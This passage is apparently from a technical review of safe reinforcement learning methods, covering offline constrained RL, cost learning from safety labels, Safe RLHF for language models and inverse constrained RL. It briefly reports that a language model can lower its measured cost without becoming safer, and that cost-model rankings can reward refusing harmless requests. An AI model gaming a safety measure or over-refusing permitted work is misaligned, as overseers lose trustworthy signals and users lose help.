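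DSRL can test for this with a noise filter, which relabels up to 10% of the high-cost trajectories as having a low cost and a high return, as if they had been lucky. With these data, CPQ had much lower returns and higher costs in Safety-Gymnasium. Gong and colleagues don't report such a test for TraC, whose ranking by return could make the problem worse. Suppose 200 of 1,000 trajectories are within budget and the filter relabels 10% of the other 800. TraC would pick the 140 with the highest returns from the 280 that now appear safe, and up to 80 of those 140 would be relabelled.

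### What happens when an agent asks for a high return

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) studies the same problem in policies that take a desired return as an input, such as the decision transformer. Such a policy picks the action that usually preceded that return in the data.

Their simplest test has three actions. One always earns 1. Another earns 1 half of the time but averages −2.5, and the third is also a gamble. The data contain each action equally often. Among the trajectories that earned 1, two-thirds took the reliable action and one-third a gamble that came off. An agent that aims for 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is

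$$\tfrac23\times1+\tfrac13\times(-2.5)\approx-0.17.$$

Even with the best target, the decision transformer averaged −0.02 in this test over three seeds. Conservative Q-learning, an offline method with a critic, scored the maximum of 1.0. In a version of the puzzle game *2048* where a win scores 1 and a loss 0, the transformer averaged 0.57 and conservative Q-learning 0.70. Training on all five million steps instead of 5% of them didn't improve the transformer's results. In Connect Four against a partly random opponent, the transformer may have beaten conservative Q-learning, but the paper gives its score as 0.8 in one place and at most 0.2 in another.

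Paster and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data, an agent trained this way can reliably reach a goal if and only if knowing that a trajectory reached it gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the actions. A high return usually doesn't meet this condition when chance affects the outcome. Neither does the label "good" in the budget example, because knowing that a gamble was good raises the probability of a zero cost from 50% to 100%.

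CDT and B2R can make the same error. If a designer asks for a return of 10 within a budget of 18, all the matching trajectories are lucky gambles. Asking for 6 would produce the safe action, but nothing in the data indicates that 10 is too much. Liu, Guo and colleagues found that CDT struggled with complex tasks in highly random environments, which fits this explanation. The problem is hard to see in many standard benchmarks because simulated walking and Atari games involve little chance.

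### Averaging out the luck

Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, replaces each trajectory's return with the average return of similar trajectories. One network sorts the trajectories into clusters, and another learns to predict the next state from the current state, the action and the cluster. The sorting network learns to form clusters that help predict the agent's actions but not the environment's response. Lucky and unlucky gambles then end up in the same cluster, and the policy trains on each cluster's average return.

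ESPER scored 1.0 on the gambling task, 0.99 in Connect Four and 0.81 in *2048*, the best or joint best result each time. The agent also earned returns close to its targets. However, ESPER needs a good model of how the environment behaves, and its two competing networks can be sensitive to their settings.

The tests covered only returns, but the same averaging could apply to costs. In the budget example, one cluster would contain all the gambles, with an average return of 10 and an average cost of 30. The other would contain the safe actions, with a return of 6 and no cost. The gambles would then correctly count as over budget. With a threshold of 8, no trajectories would count as good, so the designer would also have to lower the threshold to 6.

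A critic also averages out luck, because it learns from all the trajectories that contain a given action. Keswani and colleagues' method, FOCAL, applies this to safety with a hazard critic, which learns from a signal of −1 for a harmless state and 25 for a costly one, and estimates the worst value still to come. Half of the gamble's outcomes give −1 and half give 25, so the estimate is around 12. Any estimate above zero counts as unsafe, so the gamble is labelled unsafe even in the trajectories where it turned out to be harmless.

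FOCAL then uses these estimates to adjust or leave out each recorded action. Where the agent can still avoid every violation, FOCAL adjusts the action towards a higher return. Where a violation seems unavoidable, it adjusts the action to make the violation smaller. It leaves out unsafe actions where a safe one was available. A further term keeps the adjusted actions close to the recorded ones.

Keswani and colleagues report that FOCAL met the cost limits on all the DSRL tasks they evaluated, with returns competitive with or higher than those of other methods. FOCAL's standard is stricter than a budget, because one costly step is enough to make a state or action unsafe. In the example, it would always choose the safe action and use none of the budget of 18. It also depends on accurate critics, a dependence that Gong and colleagues designed TraC to avoid.

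## What if the cost is unknown and trajectories can only be labelled safe or unsafe?

TraC, FOCAL and the other offline methods learn from data with recorded costs, but sometimes nobody can write the cost function. For dangerous driving, it would have to cover risky overtaking, aggressive lane changes and much else, and take every nearby vehicle into account. A person can still watch a recording of a drive and judge whether it was safe. RLSF (reinforcement learning from safety feedback), an algorithm by Chirra and colleagues, learns a cost function from such judgements.

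A trajectory's label doesn't show which of its steps were unsafe. If a robot drives for 500 steps and touches a hazard only at step 312, the whole trajectory is labelled unsafe. The algorithm has to find the unsafe step by comparing trajectories. If driving across open floor is also common in safe trajectories, it probably wasn't the problem.

### Why the obvious likelihood fails

In RLSF, the evaluator (a person or a program) sees a whole trajectory and then labels it in segments of $k$ steps. A segment is unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. Chirra and colleagues chose this rule because they expect people to apply it more consistently than a count of unsafe steps or a general impression. They also assume that every state-action pair has a cost of 0 or 1 and that the designer knows the budget.

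SIM instead labels a trajectory by whether its total cost is over budget. With a budget of 25, a trajectory with ten unsafe steps is within budget for SIM but unsafe for RLSF. The two labels agree only when the budget is zero and each label covers a whole trajectory.

Let $p(s,a)$ be a neural network's estimate of the probability that a state-action pair is safe. A segment is safe only if all of its steps are, so its estimated probability of being safe is

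$$p(\text{segment})=\prod_{t} p(s_t,a_t).$$

The usual way to train the network would be to maximise the likelihood of the labels. The loss is then $-\ln p(\text{segment})$ for a safe segment and $-\ln(1-p(\text{segment}))$ for an unsafe one.

This works well for safe segments, because the logarithm turns the product into a sum and each step contributes separately. It works poorly for long unsafe segments. Suppose the network assigns each of 500 steps a 99% probability of being safe. The product is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.007, so the network already gives the label "unsafe" a probability of 99.3%. The loss is almost zero, so the network learns little more from the segment, although it hasn't identified any unsafe steps. If the network instead assigns the steps probabilities so close to 1 that their product is too, the gradient becomes enormous. When Chirra and colleagues trained a network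 with this loss, the gradients quickly vanished or exploded.

### Giving every step its segment's label

RLSF replaces $1-\prod p$ with $\prod(1-p)$ in the loss for unsafe segments. The substitute loss is

$$L=-\sum_{\text{safe segments}}\sum_t\ln p(s_t,a_t)\;-\sum_{\text{unsafe segments}}\sum_t\ln\big(1-p(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

Learning from these labels is an ordinary classification problem. The algorithm gives each step the label of its segment and trains the network to predict the label of each step individually. An unsafe step always gets the right label, because any segment that contains it is unsafe, but a harmless step gets "safe" in some segments and "unsafe" in others.

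Chirra and colleagues prove that the substitute loss is never lower than the original one, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the original loss. This bound can be very loose. For the 500-step segment above, the original loss is 0.007 and the substitute is about 2,300. A perfect network gives every harmless step $p=1$, which makes $\ln(1-p)$ minus infinity, so its substitute loss is infinite if any harmless steps occur in unsafe segments. The two losses therefore have different best solutions.

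For the substitute, the best estimate is

$$p^*(s,a)=\frac{n_G(s,a)}{n_G(s,a)+n_B(s,a)},$$

where $n_G$ and $n_B$ count how often the pair occurs in safe and unsafe segments. RLSF gives the pair a cost of 1 if $p^*$ is below one half and a cost of 0 otherwise. Suppose a harmless state-action pair occurs once in each of three unsafe segments and two safe ones. Its $p^*$ is 2/5, so RLSF treats it as costly.

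The rest of the algorithm is a loop. The agent collects trajectories, the evaluator labels some of them, the network updates its cost estimates, and PPO-Lagrangian improves the policy using those estimates in place of the true costs.

### Harmless steps that look costly

If the labels are correct, RLSF can overestimate a policy's expected cost but never underestimate it. An unsafe pair never occurs in a safe segment, so its $p^*$ is 0 and RLSF always counts it as costly. RLSF can also count a harmless pair as costly if the pair occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. The expected inferred cost of a policy is therefore its true expected cost plus the expected number of visits to these miscounted harmless pairs, with the visits discounted if the cost is.

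Suppose the budget is 25 and a policy has a true cost of 10, but spends 20 steps per episode on harmless floor that is wrongly inferred to be costly. Its inferred cost is 30, so PPO-Lagrangian makes it more cautious than necessary. But a policy whose inferred cost is within budget must also have a true cost within budget.

That guarantee assumes that the labelled data include every state-action pair, which is impossible for a robot with continuous sensors, and that no unsafe step occurs in a segment labelled safe. A single careless evaluator can break the second condition. If the evaluator overlooks an unsafe pair in three of the five segments where it occurs, the pair's $p^*$ is 3/5 and its inferred cost is zero. A trained network also only approximates $p^*$.

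Chirra and colleagues expect the overestimate to shrink with more data or shorter segments. More data removes chance errors, like the three-to-two split above. It doesn't correct the overestimate for a strip of floor just in front of a hazard if most trajectories that cross the strip go on to hit the hazard. That would take more trajectories that cross the strip safely, which the agent has little reason to produce while the strip looks costly.

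The share of unsafe segments also affects $p^*$. If 80% of the segments are unsafe, a harmless pair that is equally common in both kinds has a $p^*$ of 0.2 and looks costly. This makes long segments unsuitable for tasks with a positive budget. An agent that uses exactly its budget of 40 in a 1,000-step episode is unsafe in 4% of steps. If those steps were scattered randomly, about half of all 17-step segments would contain an unsafe step, since $0.96^{17}\approx0.5$, and practically every full trajectory would. Real violations cluster, so somewhat longer segments might work, but labels on whole trajectories would be nearly useless.

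Chirra and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. In Point Circle, where the agent has to stay between two lines, labelling whole trajectories led to only slightly overestimated costs. In Point Goal, longer segments led to a much larger overestimate and a sharp drop in performance. The robot in this task touches small obstacles only briefly, so each contact causes many harmless steps to be labelled unsafe.

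One remedy is to raise the budget by a constant to make up for the overestimate. On Car Circle, where the overestimate was fairly large, larger constants gave better results. But the policy may exceed the true budget if the constant is larger than the overestimate, and nobody knows the overestimate in advance.

### Choosing which trajectories to label

An agent may produce tens of thousands of trajectories in training, far more than a person would want to watch. In RLSF, the evaluator labels only novel trajectories, which contain at least a set number of states that the evaluator hasn't seen. The network is most likely to be wrong about these states.

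Two sensor readings are almost never identical, so RLSF groups similar states. It multiplies the list of readings by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results, which gives a short code of pluses and minuses. Similar states usually get the same code, and a state is novel if its code is new. (The paper's pseudocode reverses this test, so familiar states count as novel, but this is probably a misprint.) As the agent settles into a routine, it visits fewer new states, and the number of requests falls without a preset schedule.

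In one comparison, Chirra and colleagues selected trajectories by novelty, at random, or by how uncertain the network was. Novelty sampling did best, using about 1,950 trajectories while the other methods used 2,000 each, but each method was run only three times. The network was also less accurate on novel trajectories than on familiar ones, which novelty sampling relies on.

However, novelty sampling could make the overestimate last longer. If a harmless state first occurs in an unsafe trajectory, it looks costly and is no longer novel. The agent avoids it and never collects the safe trajectories that would correct the error. An underestimate is easier to correct because the agent keeps visiting the state and may get new labels for it. Chirra and colleagues suggest uncorrected overestimates as one reason agents became too cautious when RLSF stored only the latest 100,000 labelled steps.

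### SIM without a cost function

SIM imitates whole good trajectories and avoids whole bad ones, so it doesn't need to find the unsafe steps. Hoang and colleagues tested it without a cost function on Point Goal and Car Push, using an oracle to identify every trajectory that was over budget. They started training from an unconstrained PPO policy because their usual choice, PPO-Lagrangian, needs the cost. They report that SIM produced safe policies with returns competitive with those of PPO-Lagrangian, which still had the true cost. They show these results only as graphs.

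The oracle's label can serve as the cost in a chance constraint, so their claim that other constrained methods can't be used in this setting is too strong. PPO-Lagrangian with this cost would have been a natural baseline, but neither Hoang and colleagues nor Chirra and colleagues tried it.

Chirra and colleagues later ran SIM without the true cost on 11 tasks and compared it with RLSF. A script generated all the labels from the true cost function. The table shows averages over six runs for ten of the tasks. As in the known-cost comparison, the cost is the percentage of unsafe steps for tasks with a budget of zero and the trajectory cost for the others. Bold marks a percentage of unsafe steps above 1% or a trajectory cost over budget.

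| Task | Budget | Steps per RLSF label | SIM: return / cost | RLSF: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 0 | 500 | 22.3 / **35.2%** | 36.4 / **1.9%** |
| Car Circle | 0 | 500 | 6.3 / **4.5%** | 9.4 / 0.5% |
| Blocked Swimmer | 0 | 1,000 | 2.2 / **13.3%** | 16.1 / 0.01% |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 1,000 | 257 / 0% | 2,113 / 0.06% |
| Hopper | 0 | 1,000 | 990 / 0% | 1,409 / 0.3% |
| Walker2d | 0 | 1,000 | 993 / 0% | 2,783 / 0.05% |
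| Point Goal | 40 | 1 | 10.9 / **52.8** | 24.7 / 35.1 |
| Car Goal | 40 | 1 | 10.9 / 33.3 | 24.3 / **41.3** |
| Point Push | 35 | 1 | 3.6 / **45.4** | 2.7 / 30.5 |
| Car Push | 35 | 1 | 1.6 / **36.6** | 1.5 / 27.7 |

RLSF stayed within the limit on eight of these tasks, and SIM did so on four. On those four, SIM's return was between 12% and 70% of RLSF's. On the eleventh task, Biased Pendulum, 49% of SIM's steps were unsafe.

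This contradicts Hoang and colleagues' result on both of their tasks. SIM was over budget on Point Goal and Car Push here, although the budgets of 40 and 35 were about twice the 18 that Hoang and colleagues used in their main experiments. The standard error on Point Goal was 13, so the true average cost could be within budget, but SIM's return was also less than half of RLSF's.

When the same team gave SIM the true cost, it had earned more than twice as much reward on Point Goal and stayed within budget. SIM uses the cost only to label trajectories, and a perfect oracle gives the same labels, so the gap must come from something else. One possible cause is the starting policy, which can't come from PPO-Lagrangian when the cost is unknown. The reporting may also contribute, because the known-cost figures are the best of six runs and the unknown-cost figures are averages.

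Chirra and colleagues thought that mixing return and safety in one label might hurt SIM, so they added a baseline that labels trajectories by safety alone and adds SIM's imitation objective to the ordinary reward. This baseline was also unreliable. It matched RLSF's return on Point Circle, but 11% of its steps there were unsafe, as were 93% of its steps on Blocked Swimmer.

### How many labels did RLSF need?

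The comparison is fairest on the tasks with a budget of zero, where RLSF and SIM both got one label per trajectory. On Point Circle, RLSF used about 890 labels, while SIM had roughly ten thousand, one for each of its trajectories. RLSF still did far better, although its rate of 1.9% is above the 1% that Chirra and colleagues count as safe.

On the Goal and Push tasks, RLSF got a label for every step. In Point Goal, the evaluator saw about 7,900 trajectories of 1,000 steps each, which makes 7.9 million labels. A person giving one label per second would need three months without a break. SIM got only one label per trajectory, so RLSF had several hundred times as much information. RLSF also didn't have to work out which steps in a trajectory were responsible for its label.

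The three driving tasks also used single-step labels. Longer segments wouldn't have worked, because the untrained policy drove so badly that every segment would have been labelled unsafe. In these tasks a car changes lanes, avoids a blocked road or overtakes into oncoming traffic, and the cost depends on speed, position and the distance to other cars. RLSF was about as safe as PPO-Lagrangian given the true cost.

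RLSF can learn from whole-trajectory labels on simple tasks, but nobody has shown that it can do so on tasks with many small obstacles. The cost in those simple tasks depends only on position or speed, which probably makes unsafe steps easy to distinguish from harmless ones.

The learned costs were good enough for PPO-Lagrangian to work well. On six of the ten tasks in the table, RLSF's average return was at least 75% of the return from PPO-Lagrangian's best run with the true cost. On Blocked Swimmer, RLSF was safer than that run, which had 3.9% unsafe steps. The overestimate may have acted as a safety margin.

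A learned cost function can also be reused on a different robot, which saves expensive labelling. Chirra and colleagues trained one with the Point robot, leaving out sensor readings about the robot itself, and then used it to train the four-legged Doggo without new labels. On the Goal task, Doggo had a return of 1.20 and a cost of 37, compared with 1.45 and 41 when it trained with the true cost. On the Circle task, its return was 2.00 instead of 2.69, with fewer unsafe steps. These are averages over three runs, and all four returns were low.

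### Guarantees from labels on single steps

RLSF learns what is unsafe partly by behaving unsafely, so the agent breaks the constraint during training. Other methods avoid this by making stronger assumptions. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a cleaning robot that must not fall down the stairs or run over cables, even while it is learning. The paper's algorithm, SABRE, also uses "safe" and "unsafe" labels, but each label applies to one action in one state.

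SABRE starts with a set of candidate safety rules, one of which must be correct, and a policy that is known to be safe, such as standing still. After each label, it discards the rules that are inconsistent with that label. Suppose each rule is a speed limit for a corridor, and the labels so far are "safe" at 0.3 and "unsafe" at 0.7. Every limit between those speeds is still possible, so a speed of 0.5 is safe under some of the remaining rules and unsafe under others.

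SABRE restricts the agent to policies that are safe under all the remaining rules, and rewards it for reaching states where those rules label some action differently. Between episodes, the oracle labels such actions in the states the agent has visited, so it can label a speed of 0.5 unsafe without the robot ever trying it. Once few of these differences remain, the agent trains on the task's own reward.

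If the assumptions hold, the agent never takes an unsafe action, during training or afterwards. With high probability, the final policy's return is also within ε of the best safe policy's return. The bound on the number of labels grows with $\ln(1/\epsilon)$, while the bound on the number of episodes grows at least as fast as $1/\epsilon$. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the bound on episodes by at least ten but only about doubles the bound on labels.

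In a small test with episodes of five steps, SABRE took no unsafe actions in 7,000 episodes and reached nearly the best possible return. It needed labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds if none of the candidate rules is correct. An incorrect label could also make SABRE discard the right rule. Chirra and colleagues note that nobody had yet adapted the method to complex environments.

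Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, object to SABRE's assumption that a known safe action exists in every state. A car travelling at 100 km/h towards a brick wall one metre away has no safe action. The agent must look far enough ahead to avoid such states, so their method, LoBiSaRL, requires every step until the end of the episode to be safe with high probability.

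LoBiSaRL gives each state-action pair a safety score, which is a weighted sum of known features. A logistic curve converts the score into the probability of the label "safe", and the algorithm gradually learns the weights from the labels. It also needs a cautious policy that keeps the state from changing quickly, such as driving slowly at a constant speed. It allows an action only if switching to the cautious policy afterwards would keep the score above a threshold for the rest of the episode.

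Suppose the threshold is 7, which corresponds to a 99.9% probability that a step is safe. An action has a score of at least 10, and under the cautious policy the score can fall by at most 0.05 per step. With 40 steps left, the score can't drop below 8, so the action is allowed. With 70 steps left it could drop to 6.5, and the algorithm rejects the action. Over 50 steps at the threshold, the probability that all of them are safe is at least $0.9991^{50}$, or about 96%. (In the paper's formula for the permitted risk, the probability of an unsafe step appears where the probability of a safe one belongs.)

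Wachi and colleagues tested LoBiSaRL in 100 random grid worlds where one move in five could go astray. The table shows averages per environment.

| Agent | Reward, relative to the agent that ignores safety | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores safety | 1.00 | 26.8 |
| Uses a linear safety model | 0.73 | 18.3 |
| Checks only the next step | 0.86 | 3.3 |
| LoBiSaRL | 0.76 | 0.0 |

Looking ahead removed the last violations and reduced the reward from 0.86 to 0.76. The grid worlds followed the logistic model exactly, so the test shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold.

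SABRE and LoBiSaRL both forbid every unsafe step instead of allowing a cost budget. This suits hazards that an agent must always avoid, such as stairs and brick walls, better than tasks where brief contact with a hazard is acceptable.

### People who label a language model's answers

RLSF's labels were all simulated, but one line of work has applied the same general approach to real human judgements of language models' answers. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the answer is a trajectory whose actions are tokens. People usually judge the answer as a whole.

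Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then trains the language model to earn a high reward. Each choice has to cover both helpfulness and harm, which can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) separates the two judgements and trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm.

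Paid crowdworkers first labelled each answer as safe or harmful. An answer was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt and ranked them separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The cost model $C$ learns from both the labels and the rankings. If $y_1$ is the more harmful answer of a pair, and $s$ is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one, the loss for the pair is

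$$-\ln\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big)-\ln\sigma\big(s_1C(y_1)\big)-\ln\sigma\big(s_2C(y_2)\big),$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, as in TraC. The first term puts the two answers in the right order. The other two push harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it. If $y_1$ is harmful and $y_2$ is safe, costs of 2 and −1 give a loss of 0.49. With a cost of 1 for $y_2$, the order would still be right, but the loss would be 1.75 because a safe answer is on the wrong side of zero.

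The cost model assigns one cost to the whole answer and, unlike RLSF, doesn't identify which part is harmful. The policy has to learn which tokens to change through reinforcement learning.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. This was too hard to enforce, so they replaced it with a constraint on the average,

$$\mathbb{E}[C(y)]+d\le0,$$

where $d$ is a safety margin. They solved the new problem with a Lagrange multiplier. Unlike the costs in Safety Gym, these costs can be negative, so very safe answers can make up for harmful ones. Nine answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 8 have an average of −1. They satisfy the constraint at $d=0.5$ even though one answer in ten is harmful.

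### What Safe RLHF achieved

Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023, through three rounds of labelling and training. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, and added these prompts to the data.

According to the crowdworkers, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In direct comparisons by human judges, the final model's Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this corresponds to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the original model. The team wrote some of the evaluation prompts and took others from its own attacks, so the 2.45% may not hold for other kinds of attack.

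Part of the improvement comes from asking about helpfulness and safety separately. Crowdworkers' agreement with each other was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference instead. A model trained on the overall preferences became more helpful but improved much less in harmlessness.

The adjustable multiplier also helped. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high penalties improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the middle values of 1 and 2 did worse than the multiplier.

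The data also show how much real labels differ from RLSF's simulated ones. Two people who compared the same answers for safety disagreed about a third of the time. The cost model matched the crowdworkers' safe-or-harmful labels on 96% of test answers in the first round, but only on about 85% in the next two, after the attacks added harder prompts. RLSF's guarantee assumes that no unsafe step gets a safe label, and human labels like these would violate that assumption.

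*BeaverTails* (2023), which describes an earlier data set of this kind, had already combined a reward model and a cost model with PPO-Lagrangian to train Alpaca-7B. Training lowered the costs of the model's answers to hostile prompts, as measured by a fixed cost model. This is weaker evidence than human judgement, since a language model can learn to lower its measured cost without becoming safer. The same applies to *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), which used the cost model released with Safe RLHF for both training and evaluation. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extended the approach to models that also take images as input, and reports the best balance of helpfulness and safety among the methods it compared.

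### A dispute about the cost model

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF's cost model has a basic flaw, because the ranking forces it to give one answer in a pair a higher cost even when both are harmless. In two of the paper's examples, Safe RLHF's cost model gave safe answers scores of 0.80 and 0.70, which count as unsafe. The paper's own model scored them 0.05 and 0.35, which count as safe.

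Ranking two safe answers requires their costs to differ, but neither cost has to be above zero. Costs of −1 and −3, for example, rank the answers and still label both safe. The misjudged examples are therefore errors of a particular trained model, not an inevitable result of the loss function.

The difference can still do harm in the next stage. At a multiplier of 1, the language model loses two units of reward for choosing an answer with a cost of −1 over one with a cost of −3, although both are acceptable. If the safer answer is a refusal, this encourages the model to refuse harmless requests. The multiplier falls when the average cost is low enough, which weakens the effect, but the effect remains until the multiplier reaches zero.

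*Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the rankings with a language model trained directly on labelled examples, and the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. Dai and colleagues had tested simpler versions of both ideas. Using an ordinary safety classifier's output as the cost improved harmlessness much less than using their own cost model, and their fixed penalties did worse than the multiplier. The newer classifier has different training data and a stronger base model, LLaMA-2-7B-chat, so those results don't settle whether it works better.

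## What can be learned about safety from demonstrations?

RLSF and Safe RLHF both need someone to judge what the agent has just done. A designer often has only recordings of other drivers or robots, with no labels showing which steps were dangerous. How much the designer can learn about safety from these recordings depends on what else they know.

| Recordings | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| experts who act safely | reward | cost |
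| a few undesirable trajectories and many unlabelled ones | neither reward nor cost | reward, cost and budget |
| experts who keep to a budget | cost | reward and budget |

### What experts avoid although it would pay

Suppose expert drivers are rewarded only for arriving quickly, yet they always take a longer route when a shorter one is open. Something must forbid the shorter route. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) infers constraints in this way. In their survey of the field, Liu and colleagues describe it as a loop. The agent finds the best policy under the constraints inferred so far, then the algorithm forbids places that this policy visits and the experts don't. These steps repeat until the agent behaves like the experts.

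The maximum-entropy version, which Scobee and Sastry introduced for small deterministic tasks in 2020, turns this into a likelihood. It assumes that experts choose among the permitted trajectories and prefer those with high returns. If $F$ is the set of forbidden state-action pairs, a trajectory that avoids $F$ has the probability

$$p(\tau\mid F)=\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z(F)},\qquad Z(F)=\sum_{\tau'\text{ avoids }F}e^{R(\tau')},$$

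and any other trajectory has a probability of zero. The log-likelihood of $N$ demonstrations is then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}R(\tau_i)-N\ln Z(F).$$

The returns in the first term don't depend on $F$, so the best $F$ is the one that makes $Z(F)$ smallest. This $F$ rules out as much high-return behaviour as possible without forbidding anything the experts did.

Consider a grid where each step has a reward of −1. A robot can reach the goal in four steps across a carpet, in six through a narrow gap, or in eight along a corridor. All ten demonstrations use the corridor.

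| Forbidden | Probability of the corridor | Log-likelihood of ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.6% | −41.4 |
| the carpet | 11.9% | −21.3 |
| the carpet and the gap | 100% | 0 |

For larger problems, a neural network $\phi(s,a)$ estimates how permissible each state-action pair is, from 0 to 1, and each trajectory's weight becomes $e^{R(\tau)}\prod_t\phi(s_t,a_t)$. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is

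$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{experts}}\Big[\sum_t\nabla\ln\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\nabla\ln\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where π is the agent's current policy under the learned constraint. Training therefore raises φ where the experts go more often than the agent, and lowers it where the agent goes more often than the experts.

This model can be inaccurate when the environment is random, because it gives lucky outcomes a higher probability, as if the experts could choose them. For such environments, Liu and colleagues describe methods based on causal entropy, which measures only the randomness in the agent's own actions.

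### Several constraints for one behaviour

The demonstrations in the grid don't show which part of the carpet is dangerous. If the four-step route crosses two carpet squares, forbidding the first, the second or both gives the same likelihood. A dangerous square that lies on no useful route doesn't affect the likelihood.

Maximum likelihood can also forbid too much. Suppose a second eight-step corridor is safe, but the experts never use it. If it stays open, each demonstration has a probability of one half, and all ten have a joint probability of 1 in 1,024. Forbidding the second corridor raises the joint probability to 1. Quan, Xu and Liu (2024), in *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation*, infer constraints from a fixed data set and favour sparse ones, which forbid little, so that they transfer better to other settings. This preference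 makes a needless ban on the corridor less likely, but it can't show whether the corridor is safe.

The reward is another source of ambiguity. The experts may avoid the carpet because it slows the robot down, not because it is forbidden. Liu and colleagues note that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, which is why ICRL usually assumes that the reward is known. If that reward is wrong, the inferred constraints may be wrong too. For example, if the designer's reward accounts only for the number of steps but the experts also dislike sharp turns, the algorithm may infer a constraint against sharp turns.

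A budget is harder to infer than a ban. If the experts cross the carpet in 5% of trajectories, crossing it can't be strictly forbidden, so the algorithm has to learn both a cost and a limit on the average cost. Doubling every cost and the budget leaves the same policies feasible, so demonstrations can reveal the budget only relative to the size of the costs. If the experts stay well below the budget, their demonstrations don't reveal even its relative size.

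### Subtracting undesirable behaviour

Safe experts may be hard to find, but records of accidents and complaints often already exist. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses a small set of known undesirable trajectories and a large unlabelled set that mixes safe and undesirable behaviour. Neither set includes rewards or costs.

Their method works with occupancy measures. If a share $m$ of the unlabelled data is undesirable, then

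$$\rho^U=(1-m)\rho^S+m\rho^B,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho^S=\frac{\rho^U-m\rho^B}{1-m},$$

where $\rho^U$, $\rho^S$ and $\rho^B$ are the occupancy measures of the unlabelled data, the safe behaviour in it and the undesirable behaviour. SafeDICE looks for the policy that minimises $\text{KL}(\rho^\pi\,\|\,\rho^S)$. Jang and colleagues rejected the more obvious idea of maximising the KL divergence from the undesirable data, because that divergence has no upper limit and training would be unstable.

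Nobody knows $m$, so SafeDICE uses the largest share that it can subtract without making any frequency negative:

$$\hat m=\min_{s,a}\frac{\rho^U(s,a)}{\rho^B(s,a)}.$$

Suppose the true share is 50%:

| Behaviour | Undesirable data | Unlabelled data | True safe behaviour | SafeDICE's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crossing hazards | 20% | 10.5% | 1% | 0% |
| driving close to hazards | 30% | 24.5% | 19% | 18.4% |
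| driving across open floor | 50% | 65% | 80% | 81.6% |

The lowest ratio is 10.5/20, so the estimated share is 52.5%. It is slightly too high because the safe policy also crosses hazards occasionally. If the safe policy does something only ε times as often as the undesirable one, the estimated occupancy measure is off by at most ε in total variation, a measure of how much two distributions differ. (Jang and colleagues give a bound of ε/(1 + ε), which is slightly too low. With two actions, the error can reach ε itself.)

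In practice, a classifier estimates the ratio from samples. SafeDICE then computes a weight for each unlabelled step and trains the policy by weighted behaviour cloning. However, a minimum over noisy ratios is fragile. If one undesirable action never occurs in the unlabelled data, the exact formula gives $\hat m=0$, so the method imitates all the unlabelled data without subtracting any undesirable behaviour.

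Jang and colleagues report that SafeDICE learned safer policies than four other methods on Safety Gym and a second benchmark, without losing reward. Later studies, including *SafeMIL*, have been less favourable to SafeDICE.

### Comparing bags of trajectories

*SafeMIL* learns a cost function and then imitates the unlabelled trajectories with low predicted cost. The name refers to multiple-instance learning, where each label applies to a bag of examples and a bag is positive if it contains at least one positive example. RLSF's labelling rule has the same form, since one unsafe step makes a segment unsafe. In *SafeMIL*, however, the bags contain trajectories or short pieces of them, and the positive examples are the safe trajectories.

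One bag of $K$ trajectories comes from the undesirable set and another from the unlabelled set. The score of a bag is its average estimated cost,

$$S(\mathcal B)=\frac1K\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal B}\sum_t\gamma^t\hat c(s_t,a_t),$$

and the cost network $\hat c$ learns by minimising $-\ln\sigma\big(S(\mathcal B_{bad})-S(\mathcal B_{unlabelled})\big)$, where σ is the sigmoid function. This pushes the undesirable bag's score above the other's. The policy then clones the unlabelled data with a weight of $e^{-\hat C(\tau)/\beta}$ for each trajectory, where $\hat C(\tau)$ is its estimated cost. At β = 0.5, the value in the experiments, a trajectory with an estimated cost of 0.5 has a weight of 0.37, and one with a cost of 3 has a weight of 0.002.

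In theory, if a share $q$ of the unlabelled trajectories is safe, the undesirable bag has a higher true cost than a bag of $K$ unlabelled trajectories with probability $1-(1-q)^K$, the chance that the unlabelled bag contains at least one safe trajectory. This assumes that all undesirable trajectories have nearly the same cost. If their costs have a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 30, one safe trajectory with a cost of 10 lowers the average of a 128-trajectory bag by about 0.8, while the standard deviation of that average is about 2.7. Large bags probably help mainly because they average out the variation between trajectories.

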